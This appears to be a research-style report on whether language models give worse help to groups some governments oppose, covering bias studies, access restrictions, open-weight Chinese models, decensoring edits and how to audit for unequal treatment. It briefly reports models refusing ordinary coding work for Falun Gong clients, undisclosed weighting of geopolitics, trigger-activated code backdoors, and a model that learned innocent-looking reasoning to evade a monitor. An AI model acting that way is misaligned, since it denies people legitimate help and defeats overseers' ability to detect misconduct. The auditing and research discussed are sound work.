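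A model without any political training could still disadvantage a persecuted group because of its members' education or English. A Uyghur refugee with interrupted schooling and hesitant English might get worse answers than a Swedish engineer, even if the model has learned nothing negative about Uyghurs. A fair test of ethnicity's effect would therefore have to give both users the same education and quality of English.

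### Political identity and foreign endorsements

Gupta and colleagues describe an older study in which ChatGPT-3.5 was told to adopt various identities, including political ones, and showed measurable bias with 80% of them. Because the model is long obsolete and was playing these people instead of helping them, the result is at most a hint about how a current model would treat a user who mentions supporting a particular party.

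A newer study, *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), tested how four models react to foreign governments. Each model rated two policy proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and the other for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Only the named supporter of each proposal changed, between the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. Chupilkin ran each combination ten times asking only for a score, then repeated the experiment asking for a short justification as well.

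The table shows how many points each model took off when China or Russia replaced the United States as the supporter, averaged over both proposals.

| Model | China, score only | Russia, score only | China, with justification | Russia, with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −13.9 | −17.3 | −12.0 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | −17.5 | −15.1 | −18.1 | −22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.1 | −48.8 | −15.8 | −32.8 |
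| DeepSeek Chat | −0.4 | −4.2 | −13.3 | −27.0 |

Proposals with EU support scored about the same as those with American support. The three American models gave clearly lower scores to the same proposals when China or Russia supported them. Claude's scores fell much more for the cyberattack system (about 27 points with Chinese support and 29 with Russian support) than for the customs platform (8 points and 1 point).

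DeepSeek scored proposals about equally for all four supporters when it gave only a score, but took off 13 points for Chinese support when it also had to explain its rating. In its explanations, it mentioned doubts about trust and data sharing. A model from a company under Chinese content rules can therefore repeat Western suspicions of China, at least on technical proposals like these.

These ratings are only loosely related to equal-quality help. A government's support can be relevant, since a country that backs a shared system for reporting cyberattacks might gain access to the reports. The experiment had no version of the proposals without a supporter, so it can't show whether the models lowered scores for Chinese and Russian support or raised them for American and European support. Ten runs per combination measure how consistent a model is on these two proposals, but can't show whether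 it would respond the same way to others. Still, a ministry that used one of the American models to compare suppliers' plans could get a lower score for the Chinese-backed plan without asking the model to consider geopolitics. Chupilkin points out that the model may weigh this factor without disclosing it.

The study also suggests that a gap can match a government's list of opponents without government direction. Three American models marked down China and Russia, which are rivals of the United States, although no American law required it. The models may have learned to do this from news and other text in their training data, or from fine-tuning.

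A model's refusals are therefore better evidence of a government's influence when they match a list of opponents that few others share. DeepSeek-R1's refusals to help the Islamic State, for example, aren't evidence of Beijing's influence, because many other governments also oppose the group. Falun Gong and Uyghur associations, however, are opponents mainly of the Chinese government, and Western news often describes their members as victims of persecution. If a model refuses to write ordinary code for them, the most likely explanations are Chinese political training and training text that the Chinese state controls.

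### Limits on who may use a model

Companies can also treat people unequally by not serving them at all. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's existing block on China and some other places to organisations controlled by companies from those places, wherever the organisations operate. The rule covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Swedish software firm would lose access if a Chinese company bought 60% of it, even if its staff and customers stayed the same.

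Anthropic cited security and competition. It said Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use its models to improve their own through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

A published limit on access differs from an undisclosed drop in quality because the people it excludes know about it and can look for another product. It also applies regardless of politics within China. Neither a state-owned bank nor a dissident in Beijing can buy a subscription, though the dissident may have fewer good alternatives because the legal ones all come from companies under Chinese content rules.

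Limits on access can also lead to worse answers. Some blocked users go through resellers, who pass requests on to the model and sell the answers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes research by CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute, in which a resold "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, while the real model scored about 84% through Google. Some resellers may be supplying a cheaper model under Gemini's name. Some also collect and sell users' requests, which could be dangerous for an activist.

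### The dispute over Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic's attempts to detect users who got around its block caused a public dispute. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs code on the user's computer. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a version released on 2 April secretly checked users who connected through a proxy, an intermediate server. It checked whether the computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time, and whether the connection went through Chinese web addresses or AI laboratories.

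The program changed the date format in the system prompt and used a slightly different apostrophe in "Today's date is", depending on the result of the check. Anthropic could see these differences, which were invisible to users. The release notes didn't mention the check, and a Reddit user eventually exposed it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called it an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and said the next release would remove it.

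On 8 July a cybersecurity platform of China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code that it said could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*). The platform told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised people in China to use the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

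That reply doesn't address the complaint about consent, and Chow notes that Anthropic had already confirmed the hidden code the week before. But the warning also came while each government was treating the other country's AI as a threat. In the same week, two US House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026).

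The dispute was about surveillance and access. None of these reports describes worse answers for the users the check flagged. Quality could still differ, because the altered date and apostrophe were part of the model's instructions, and coding models sometimes react to trivial changes in a prompt. Someone could test this by giving an affected version the same tasks through a proxy, with the clock set first to Shanghai time and then to Tokyo time.

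The check was also a crude way to find Chinese AI laboratories. Urumqi is the capital of Xinjiang, so a Uyghur programmer there who used a proxy to avoid censorship could have triggered it as easily as an engineer at a laboratory.

### What a fair comparison shows

To separate the effect of government direction from ordinary unequal treatment, a tester can subtract the gap in less directed models from the gap in the directed ones:

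excess gap(g) = gap(g) in directed models − gap(g) in comparison models

Chinese models treat political requests much more unequally than American models do. In Liu and colleagues' test, setting a lawful political request in China instead of a foreign democracy raised refusals by 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, a difference of 39 points. DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong are almost all in excess of the Western rate, because Western models almost never refused. Research on American models has found no similar refusals to do harmless technical work because the client belongs to a movement that one government has banned.

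The evidence on code quality is much weaker. Neither CrowdStrike nor Hirundo published comparable flaw rates for an American model, so nobody can calculate how much larger the gaps for Tibetan clients or the Hong Kong democracy group are than an American model's. The gaps are also small enough to have an ordinary cause. A librarian's biography lowered Claude Opus's average correctness by more points than any gap Hirundo found, though most of that drop came from answers that contained no code.

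Booz Allen ran an American model on the same tasks, but its published scores don't cover these clients. The most useful addition would be to run Hirundo's test on an American model of similar size. If that model's apps also leaked more secrets when the client was a Hong Kong democracy group, the gap could be explained without Chinese political training.

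## What does releasing the weights change?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can control the copies. Political behaviour in those weights can then reach people who have never heard of the original model. But outsiders can also study that behaviour and try to remove it, which they can't do with a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

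### How widely do people use Chinese weights?

Most developers who publish weights do so on Hugging Face, an American website. Its spring report put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%, more than any other country's (Hugging Face, 2026). The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Together, these leave less than a quarter for everyone else, yet Hugging Face also attributes about half of its all-time downloads to individuals and groups with no clear home country. The 41% may therefore be a share of only the downloads Hugging Face could assign to a country.

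The share also depends on which models one counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and left out other kinds, such as image generators. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of the tracked models' 2.04 billion downloads, or 56%.

Neither figure measures the number of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or an automated program requests a model's files. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download, while a script that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year. Tiny models, those with fewer than a billion weights, also account for 83% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and many of them search or label text rather than hold conversations.

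Lambert and Brand also counted derivative models. In February 2026, 70% of new ones started from a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023. These figures cover only derivatives that name their parent on Hugging Face, have more than five downloads and build on one of the tracked models, though Luria cites the 70% as a share of all newly fine-tuned models. Models that companies fine-tune privately are not counted.

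Alibaba's Qwen alone accounts for 69 of those 70 percentage points, so tests of Qwen are much more relevant to derivative models than tests of DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In January 2026, Chinese models processed 72.7% of the text handled by the most popular open models there.

Several well-known American products run on Chinese weights. Luria reports that Cursor, a coding tool, and Harvey, a legal AI company, built models on Moonshot's Kimi, and that Thomson Reuters built one on Qwen. DoorDash uses Kimi for programming. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

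After investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer for seven months, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded in a joint report that American companies already use Chinese weights widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees want American companies to have a domestic alternative, but they acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash, quoted in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that Chinese models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise.

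### From download to product

If a travel company downloads a Qwen model to run a customer-service assistant on its own servers, the first change is that Alibaba's service filter no longer applies, which can matter a lot. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues distinguish refusals that developers train into a model from blocking by outside censorship services, and note that trained refusals may not be reliable enough for strict control.

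SpeechMap, a public research project, tested Qwen3's open weights in May 2025 and found broad censorship of criticism of China, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English and less consistent in Finnish. Some early testers thought removing the filter was enough. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* compared downloadable models with the versions Chinese regulators had approved and called the downloadable ones "uncensored", a description that doesn't fit Qwen3.

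The travel company then writes its own system prompt and perhaps fine-tunes the model on old conversations with customers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it probably does little to change the model's answers about Tiananmen Square, because those conversations rarely mention it. Fine-tuning on a broader range of examples can have more effect. Willison (2024) relays an early test in which some derivatives of Qwen 2 seemed to have lost its censorship. Ozerov found that some newer Qwen derivatives lean less towards China than the originals, although the original lean "can still creep out".

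Finally, the company gives the assistant a new name and sells it to hotels. Nobody has to tell the hotels or their guests that it is based on Qwen. A guest who gets a suspicious answer can't look up tests of the underlying model without knowing which model it is. The hotel can't either, unless it asks its supplier and gets an honest answer.

### What derivative models inherit

The best evidence that political behaviour persists in other companies' products comes from decision models, which judge what an AI system may answer or do. Leybovich tested them on 496 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair about China and the other about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would restrict each request.

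Perplexity's main decision model, built on Qwen, rated the Chinese requests 16 points higher on average. Cloudflare's faster model, also built on Qwen, rated them 15.8 points higher. OpenAI's decision model showed almost no difference (−0.2 points).

A company that runs Qwen on its own servers to avoid Alibaba's filter could therefore install an American filter that is also stricter about Chinese topics. If that filter blocks questions about a Uyghur organisation, the company's staff would probably attribute the block to an ordinary safety setting.

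The base model isn't the only influence, however. Four of the tested products have the same base, Qwen3.8-27B, but quite different gaps:

| Decision model | China gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare's clef | 10.1 |
| AutoTrust's Decider Pro | 12.2 |
| Perplexity's pplx-decider | 16.0 |
| vLLM Semantic Router's d3 | 23.1 |

The vendors' own training or settings must account for much of this variation. One small Qwen derivative had a gap of only 1.3 points, while Google's decision model, which isn't based on Qwen, had one of 5.1. A model can therefore have a small gap with or without a Chinese base.

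Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen, because editing the Qwen part of each model reduced the gap by 46% to 82% (excluding one model that had almost no gap). The result fits that explanation, but training a model to be less restrictive about China might narrow the gap whatever its source. A better experiment would apply one vendor's training to both Qwen and a non-Chinese model of similar size, then compare the two. Hirundo wrote the test and sells the edits, so an independent replication would be useful.

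There is much less evidence that derivative models inherit gaps in code quality. CrowdStrike's study found similar results in a smaller DeepSeek model, but that model had been trained on R1's answers, so the results are more about imitating R1 than reusing its weights. Hirundo's coding experiment didn't include any product that another company had built on Qwen3-Coder.

There seems to be no published test of Cursor's model that changes only the client's name. Its base, Kimi K2.5, may not have a gap to pass on, since Booz Allen found none, at least for a US federal agency. Further training on code could also shrink any gap. A tester could ask both models to write the same programs for a Hong Kong democracy group and for a football club, then compare the gaps.

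### What outsiders can do with the weights

Because R1's weights are public, testers can repeat CrowdStrike's experiment on a fixed version of the model. The same isn't true of a closed model, because its provider can change or withdraw it at any time. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

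Researchers with the weights can also examine the model's internals. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed that access to adjust Qwen's feature for party alignment. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT-6. They can ask those models questions, but they must rely on their developers for evidence about what produces the answers.

This makes the evidence uneven. Some of the most detailed findings against Chinese models exist because their developers published the weights, while outsiders can't examine closed American models as closely. A buyer who only counts published faults could prefer the model that outsiders have examined least.

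A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep a lot hidden, including the training data. Running a model as large as R1 takes expensive hardware, which few refugee associations own. If an association rents access from a hosting company instead, it has to trust that company's settings, which can change the model's answers.

Releasing the weights also lets people remove a model's safeguards. According to the House committees, anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can do this to Zhipu's newest model, which can build complete cyberattack tools. An activist group can use open weights to remove censorship, but someone else could use them to attack that group's website.

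### Attempts to remove the censorship

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. The training covered about 300 censored topics. In Perplexity's own tests, graded by humans and AI models, the new model answered sensitive questions and did about as well as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

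Rager and colleagues at Northeastern University later found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered freely at full precision, but a compressed copy again produced refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions. Many people compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, so compressed versions need testing too.

Perplexity's experience also shows how easily the problem can return in another product. The company knew enough about Chinese censorship to build R1 1776, yet the decision model it later built on Qwen had one of the larger gaps in Leybovich's test.

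Several companies have since edited Qwen models:

| Editor and model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6-35B | Hirundo's own 500 | 89.8% censored or aligned with the party | 2.8% |
| Interpretic, Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu | 98 answers censored (87%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Nous Research, Qwen3.8-27B | Its own 803 | 22% containing propaganda | 0.9% |

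In each case, the organization that edited the model also measured the results. Hirundo also wrote its own test questions. Interpretic used other researchers' questions, which is better, but it had an unnamed AI model grade the answers and mentions no human check. It also published no paper or code, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the test questions while making the edit. It tested the political questions only in Chinese.

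The starting figures vary widely even for the same model. Interpretic's AI grader judged 87% of the original Qwen3.8-27B's answers censored, while Nous Research found propaganda in only 22%. Interpretic asked in Chinese about subjects that Pan and Xu had chosen for their sensitivity. Nous Research built its questions from English-language sources, covered broader subjects such as education and the environment, and looked for official claims rather than refusals. The 87% figure therefore describes the model's answers to one set of questions, and an ordinary user might rarely encounter censorship.

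None of these edits guarantees that the new answers are true, and Interpretic itself warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Multiverse Computing (2026), which edited Qwen and Zhipu models, measured how far their response rates moved towards those of uncensored models. But a model can respond to every question and get many wrong, as Frank's edited Qwen3-8B did. If a developer excluded accurate sources from the training data, removing the refusals won't restore the missing facts.

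Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes the most informative test, because it measured facts separately from propaganda. For each question, the company took two to four required facts from a dated source article. The judge, Grok 4.7, wasn't shown which model had written each answer. It checked whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact, and had to quote a phrase to label anything propaganda. Nous Research also published the questions, facts and judge's instructions.

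The average fact score rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, a smaller change than the fall in propaganda. Because any contradicted fact reduced an answer's score to zero, the model could improve just by no longer contradicting facts. If every propaganda answer had scored zero and then became as good as the rest, the average would rise to 2.32 / 0.78 = 2.97, almost exactly the new score. This calculation is rough because some propaganda answers did state the facts, but it suggests that the retraining removed false answers more than it taught the model anything new.

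Zhipu's GLM 5.3 scored 3.10 for facts, even though 15% of its answers contained propaganda. A reader who chose the edited Qwen instead would get slightly less complete information on average, but far fewer official claims presented as true.

An edit that works on one model may not work on the next. In a hobbyist's small test on FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, training data that fixed a Qwen3.6 model's answers to all 18 political questions raised Qwen3.8's score only from 10 to 12. Eighteen questions are far too few to measure the difference well, and Nous Research had better results with Qwen3.8 using other data. Still, a company that replaces its edited model with a newer Qwen has to edit and test the new one.

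### Whose preferences replace the old ones?

Critics can reasonably object that these companies replace one government's preferences with another set. The companies are largely open about this. Perplexity named its model after the year of American independence, Hirundo calls its method "Westernization", and Nous Research says it trained its model to "reinforce Western values".

Nous Research's test can't settle the objection, because its propaganda score covers only the Chinese state's account. An answer that repeated an American government's false claim would count as free of propaganda. An answer would count as containing propaganda if it endorsed the Chinese government's conduct, even if it stated all the required facts. That endorsement may be objectionable, but it is an opinion, not a factual error. The test's judge, Grok 4.7, was also the least pro-China model in Ozerov's comparison,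 which adds to the doubt.

The company replies that different groups should be able to train models according to their own values, and that open weights let them do so. It adds that the leading AI companies all have similar worldviews and have shown political bias themselves. This is a good argument for having many models, but having many models doesn't help a hotel guest who has no say in which one the hotel uses.

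A better reply is that anyone can check an edit against documented facts. The camps in Xinjiang are documented, so testing whether a model acknowledges them doesn't depend on Western taste. A Chinese researcher who distrusts Nous Research can read the source articles, dispute a required fact, and rerun the test with another judge. Open weights let the researcher do this for both the original and the edited model.

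Such a test would be fairer if it covered more than one government. It could ask about detention without trial at Guantánamo Bay as well as in Xinjiang, with the facts each answer must include chosen in advance. An edit that made a model more accurate about China but more evasive about the United States would then show up as a new bias. Questions of value, such as how much power a state should have over its economy, can't be checked against a list of facts, so the editor's preferences will decide at least part of the answer.

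## How can an auditor tell unequal help from chance?

An organisation that builds on someone else's model can test it before relying on it. Suppose a Swedish city has bought a model derived from Qwen. Residents ask it about permits, grants and benefits, and the city's programmers use it to write websites for local associations. The city hires an auditor to check whether Uyghur, Tibetan and other associations that Beijing opposes get help as good as everyone else's.

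### Choosing the clients

To limit false alarms, the auditor should choose the groups beforehand, from the directing government's own documents. China's technical standard for AI names no organisations, so the auditor has to look at bans, sanctions and arrest warrants. China bans Falun Gong. In December 2024 its foreign ministry announced sanctions against two Canadian organisations, the Uyghur Rights Advocacy Project and the Canada Tibet Committee. Hong Kong's police have offered rewards for help in arresting democracy activists who live abroad.

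The auditor then gives each of these groups two counterparts of the same type, one harmless and one that a different government treats as an opponent:

| Opposed by Beijing | Opposed by another government | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur cultural association | Crimean Tatar cultural association | Estonian cultural association |
| Tibetan cultural association | Kurdish cultural association | Portuguese cultural association |
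| Falun Gong association | Jehovah's Witnesses association | Methodist association |
| Hong Kong democracy group | Belarusian democracy group | Swedish youth parliament |

The middle column helps identify the cause of any gap. Russia has banned both the Crimean Tatars' representative body and the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremist. If the model writes worse code for both Uyghurs and Crimean Tatars, it may have learned to associate persecuted peoples with conflict. If it writes worse code only for the Uyghur association, Chinese influence is a better explanation. The Belarusian group is the weakest comparison, because Beijing may dislike democracy movements in general.

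### Tasks and measures

The auditor takes real requests from the city's logs, removes personal details and changes only the client's name. No single measure suits all of them:

| Task | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build a membership website | Share of working sites that ready-made attacks break into | Misses flaws that no attack covers |
| Check existing code | Share of deliberately planted flaws that the model finds | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
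| Explain how to apply for a grant | Share of required facts in the answer, such as the deadline and the right to appeal | Ignores tone and clarity |
| Draft a letter to a landlord | Scores from people who don't know the client | Slow, and graders disagree |
| All of these | Share of requests refused or evaded | Says nothing about the quality of the answers |

Before the graders see the letters, the auditor replaces every client's name with "the association". Other details may still reveal the client, so the graders should also guess who it was. If they guess right much more often than by chance, their scores may reflect their own opinions of the group.

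The auditor should write down the tasks, measures and main comparisons before running anything, and report each measure separately. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same after harmful training, even though some of the seven had clearly changed. A city that averaged code security with the politeness of letters could miss a gap between groups in the same way.

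The auditor puts each request in a new conversation and runs the requests in random order. If all the Uyghur requests ran on Monday and all the Estonian ones on Friday, a model update on Wednesday could look like unequal treatment.

The auditor should test the model with the same settings the city uses. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller advises against reducing the randomness in a model's choice of words to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make results vary more from one question to the next.

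Whether the model reasons before it answers can matter even more. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan didn't compare clients, so we don't know whether reasoning can also hide unequal help. Even so, a city that turns reasoning off to save money should not rely on a test run with reasoning on.

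Two further checks, both adapted from Kaplan's method, test the audit itself. First, the auditor compares two separate batches of answers for the same harmless client, which should show no gap beyond chance. Then a colleague secretly swaps flawed programs into one harmless client's results until the failure rate in those results rises by five percentage points. If the analysis doesn't detect that gap, it can't be trusted to detect a real one of the same size.

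### Why refusals can't simply be left out

When a model refuses to write a program, there are no security flaws to count, so testers often drop refusals and compare only the programs it did write, which can reverse the result.

Suppose there are 50 easy tasks, on which the model's code fails 10% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it fails 50% of the time. For the Estonian association, the model attempts all 100 and fails 30. For the Uyghur association, it refuses 40 of the hard tasks and fails at the same rates on the rest, so it fails 5 of the 50 easy tasks and 5 of the 10 remaining hard ones, or 10 out of 60. The failure rate on attempted tasks is 17% for the Uyghur association and 30% for the Estonian one, so the Uyghur association appears to get better help even though the model refused 40 of its tasks.

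The model's code for any given task was equally good for both clients. But if the model had refused 40 easy tasks instead, the Uyghur association's failure rate would have been 43%, and the auditor might have wrongly concluded that the model writes worse code for Uyghurs.

The auditor can solve this by reporting the refusal rate, the failure rate among answers, and the share of all requests that ended in a working, secure program. In the first case, that share is 70% for the Estonian association and 50% for the Uyghur one, the difference that matters most to them. The auditor can also compare failure rates on only the tasks that the model attempted for both clients. That removes the distortion in this example, but the result then applies only to the kinds of task that the model attempts for everyone.

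### How many answers are enough?

Suppose that 20% of the websites for the harmless client fail an attack, and the city wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The chance that a test detects a real gap of a given size is called its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of answers needed for each client is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

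The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the gap squared, so small gaps take a very large number of answers to detect. To detect a rise from 20% to 22.5%, the auditor would need about 4,200 answers per client.

Testing more groups also raises the number of answers each group needs. If the auditor compared 120 groups and divided the 5% threshold by 120, the 1.96 would become 3.53. Each group would then need about 2,660 answers, or nearly 320,000 in total, not counting those for the harmless clients. The city's audit has four main comparisons, each between a group that Beijing opposes and its harmless counterpart. Correcting for four comparisons requires only about 1,550 answers per client, which is another reason to choose the groups in advance.

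These figures assume that every answer comes from a different task. Miller's formula shows what happens when the auditor gives the same tasks to both clients and runs each task several times:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (B + W/K) / gap²

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs of each task for each client. B measures how much the true gap differs from task to task, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Pairing makes B small because task difficulty largely cancels out. Extra runs reduce the effect of W but can't reduce B.

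To see the effect, suppose that half of the variation in failures comes from the difficulty of the tasks and half from luck on each run, and that the tasks' difficulty for the two clients has a correlation of 0.9. A single comparison between 20% and 25% then needs roughly these numbers:

| Runs of each task | Tasks | Answers per client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 5 | 165 | 825 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 |

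Pairing alone cuts the number of answers needed from 1,090 to 600. Repeating each task increases the number of answers but greatly reduces the number of tasks. This is often worthwhile, because people have to prepare the tasks, while a computer can run them overnight. With five runs of each task and the correction for four comparisons, the city needs about 235 tasks. If the auditor rounds that up to 240 and includes all 12 clients, the model has to write 14,400 programs. The auditor should run a small pilot first, since the real values of B and W may be quite different from those used here.

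Running each task more times can't make up for having too few tasks. Under the same assumptions, a test with 50 tasks, the number CrowdStrike used, couldn't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 5.3 points even with unlimited runs. With eight tasks, as in Booz Allen's study, the limit would be about 13 points.

That limit applies to conclusions about programming in general. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of guidance on statistics for AI tests, distinguishes performance on a test's questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. A tester who runs eight tasks enough times can measure the gap on those eight very precisely. But the city cares about the websites it will need next year, so its test needs many different tasks.

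### When there is no agreed right answer

The city's service will also get questions that have no checklist. A teacher might ask for a short, balanced account of Taiwan's political status for class. Comparing answers across clients doesn't help much here, because the model might give everyone the same slanted account.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Arbabi and Kerschbaum, avoids having to define a neutral answer by comparing the model with other models. They sent the same questions to eight models and chatbots and measured how far each one's answers differed from the rest, in two ways:

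- Software converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers of similar meaning. A model's score was the average distance between its answers and the other models' answers.
- An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 10 (full censorship or refusal). For each question, Arbabi and Kerschbaum subtracted the median score of the other models, then took the median of these differences.

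DeepSeek-R1, when used through DeepSeek's own service, differed clearly from the comparison models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. Its average distance was 0.056, against 0.023 for the comparison models, and two AI judges scored it 6 and 7 points above them. It showed no significant difference on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in the United States, so R1 was not simply an unusual model or cautious about all politics.

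On the Chinese questions, the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had almost the same distance score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its difference from R1 on DeepSeek's own service could come from a filter or system prompt in that service, or from a different version of the model. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found a similar pattern with no government involved. Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers to questions about Meta, while the open-weight Llama 4 did not. An audit of "DeepSeek-R1" or "Llama 4" is therefore incomplete without the name of the host.

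The AWS result doesn't show that R1's weights are free of political training, because CrowdStrike ran them outside DeepSeek's service and still got frequent refusals for Falun Gong. The judge's result is a median, so a model could censor 40 of the 100 questions and still show no difference on that measure.

The choice of comparison models can reverse the result. Most of those in the study were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that Chinese ones might have given a different result. If four of the seven comparison models repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan, the median answer would be Beijing's position, and a model that described the dispute fairly would stand out. The method finds unusual answers, but someone still has to decide whether they are wrong.

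One suggested way to test the comparison group is to treat each model in it as the suspect in turn. When this was done on the American questions, the distance measure flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot as outliers. The AI judges found nothing unusual about either, so the difference was probably one of style. The check can't reveal a bias that all the comparison models share.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also tested the method by adding known amounts of bias to a small Llama model. They trained it on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and from Claude, and its scores rose as DeepSeek's share increased from 25% to 100%. The judges' individual scores were less reliable. On a shorter, 4-point scale, the two judges' agreement on the Chinese questions was only 0.39, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, yet both judges' scores led to the same conclusion about R1.

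For the teacher's question, the city could compare its model with several Chinese, American and European ones and have people read the answers that stand out. It should also record refusals and official claims separately, because the 10-point scale combines them and a high score could mean either.

### What more access adds

Anyone can run most of this audit through a model's publicly available service. For measuring a gap, asking more questions may be more useful than seeing inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained software to estimate how differently small prediction models treated two groups. When the software was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut its error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the models' internal activity cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were tiny models with five inputs,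 but the same reasoning should apply to chatbots, because a gap in the quality of answers is visible in the answers themselves.

An auditor's access to the model matters much more if the provider might cheat, for instance by recognising the auditor's account and giving it better answers. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues had a dishonest developer sometimes report a model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions could do no better than guess which responses were false, however many queries they made. Auditors got better at detecting false responses as they saw more of the model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

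The city has its own system prompt and logs, which most outside researchers lack. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this "grey-box" access. With these records, the auditor can use realistic tasks and check whether the city's instructions cause the gap. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for a limited view of a model's internals, so an audit report should list what the auditor could see.

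Some providers also show the model's written reasoning, which can reveal information that the answer leaves out. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of material censored in China. For 72 of them, the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 harmless topics, but even if the underlying rate were the same, a sample of 20 would show no cases about one time in ten. Reasoning can also mislead. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it planning to misbehave. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave.

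An auditor who has the weights can run a fixed version of the model, examine its internal features for political alignment and retrain it to test possible causes. Training records could show whether the developer paired Uyghur names with refusals, official statements or bad code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts access to training data, source code and a company's internal documents in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access, and notes that outsiders currently get very little of it. Without such records, an auditor can show that a gap exists but will struggle to tell whether it was deliberate.

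### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the city's audit finds a 20% failure rate for both the Uyghur and the Estonian association. With 240 tasks and five runs of each, the true gap could still be nearly 3 percentage points in either direction. If the city decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 5 points, it can reasonably call the help equal by this measure. That conclusion covers only the clients, tasks, languages, settings and model version that the auditor tested.

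Rare problems are harder to rule out. If none of the 1,200 programs for the Uyghur association contains a backdoor, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. A system that adds backdoors only in response to a particular trigger could add none to these 1,200 programs and still add one every time someone uses that trigger.

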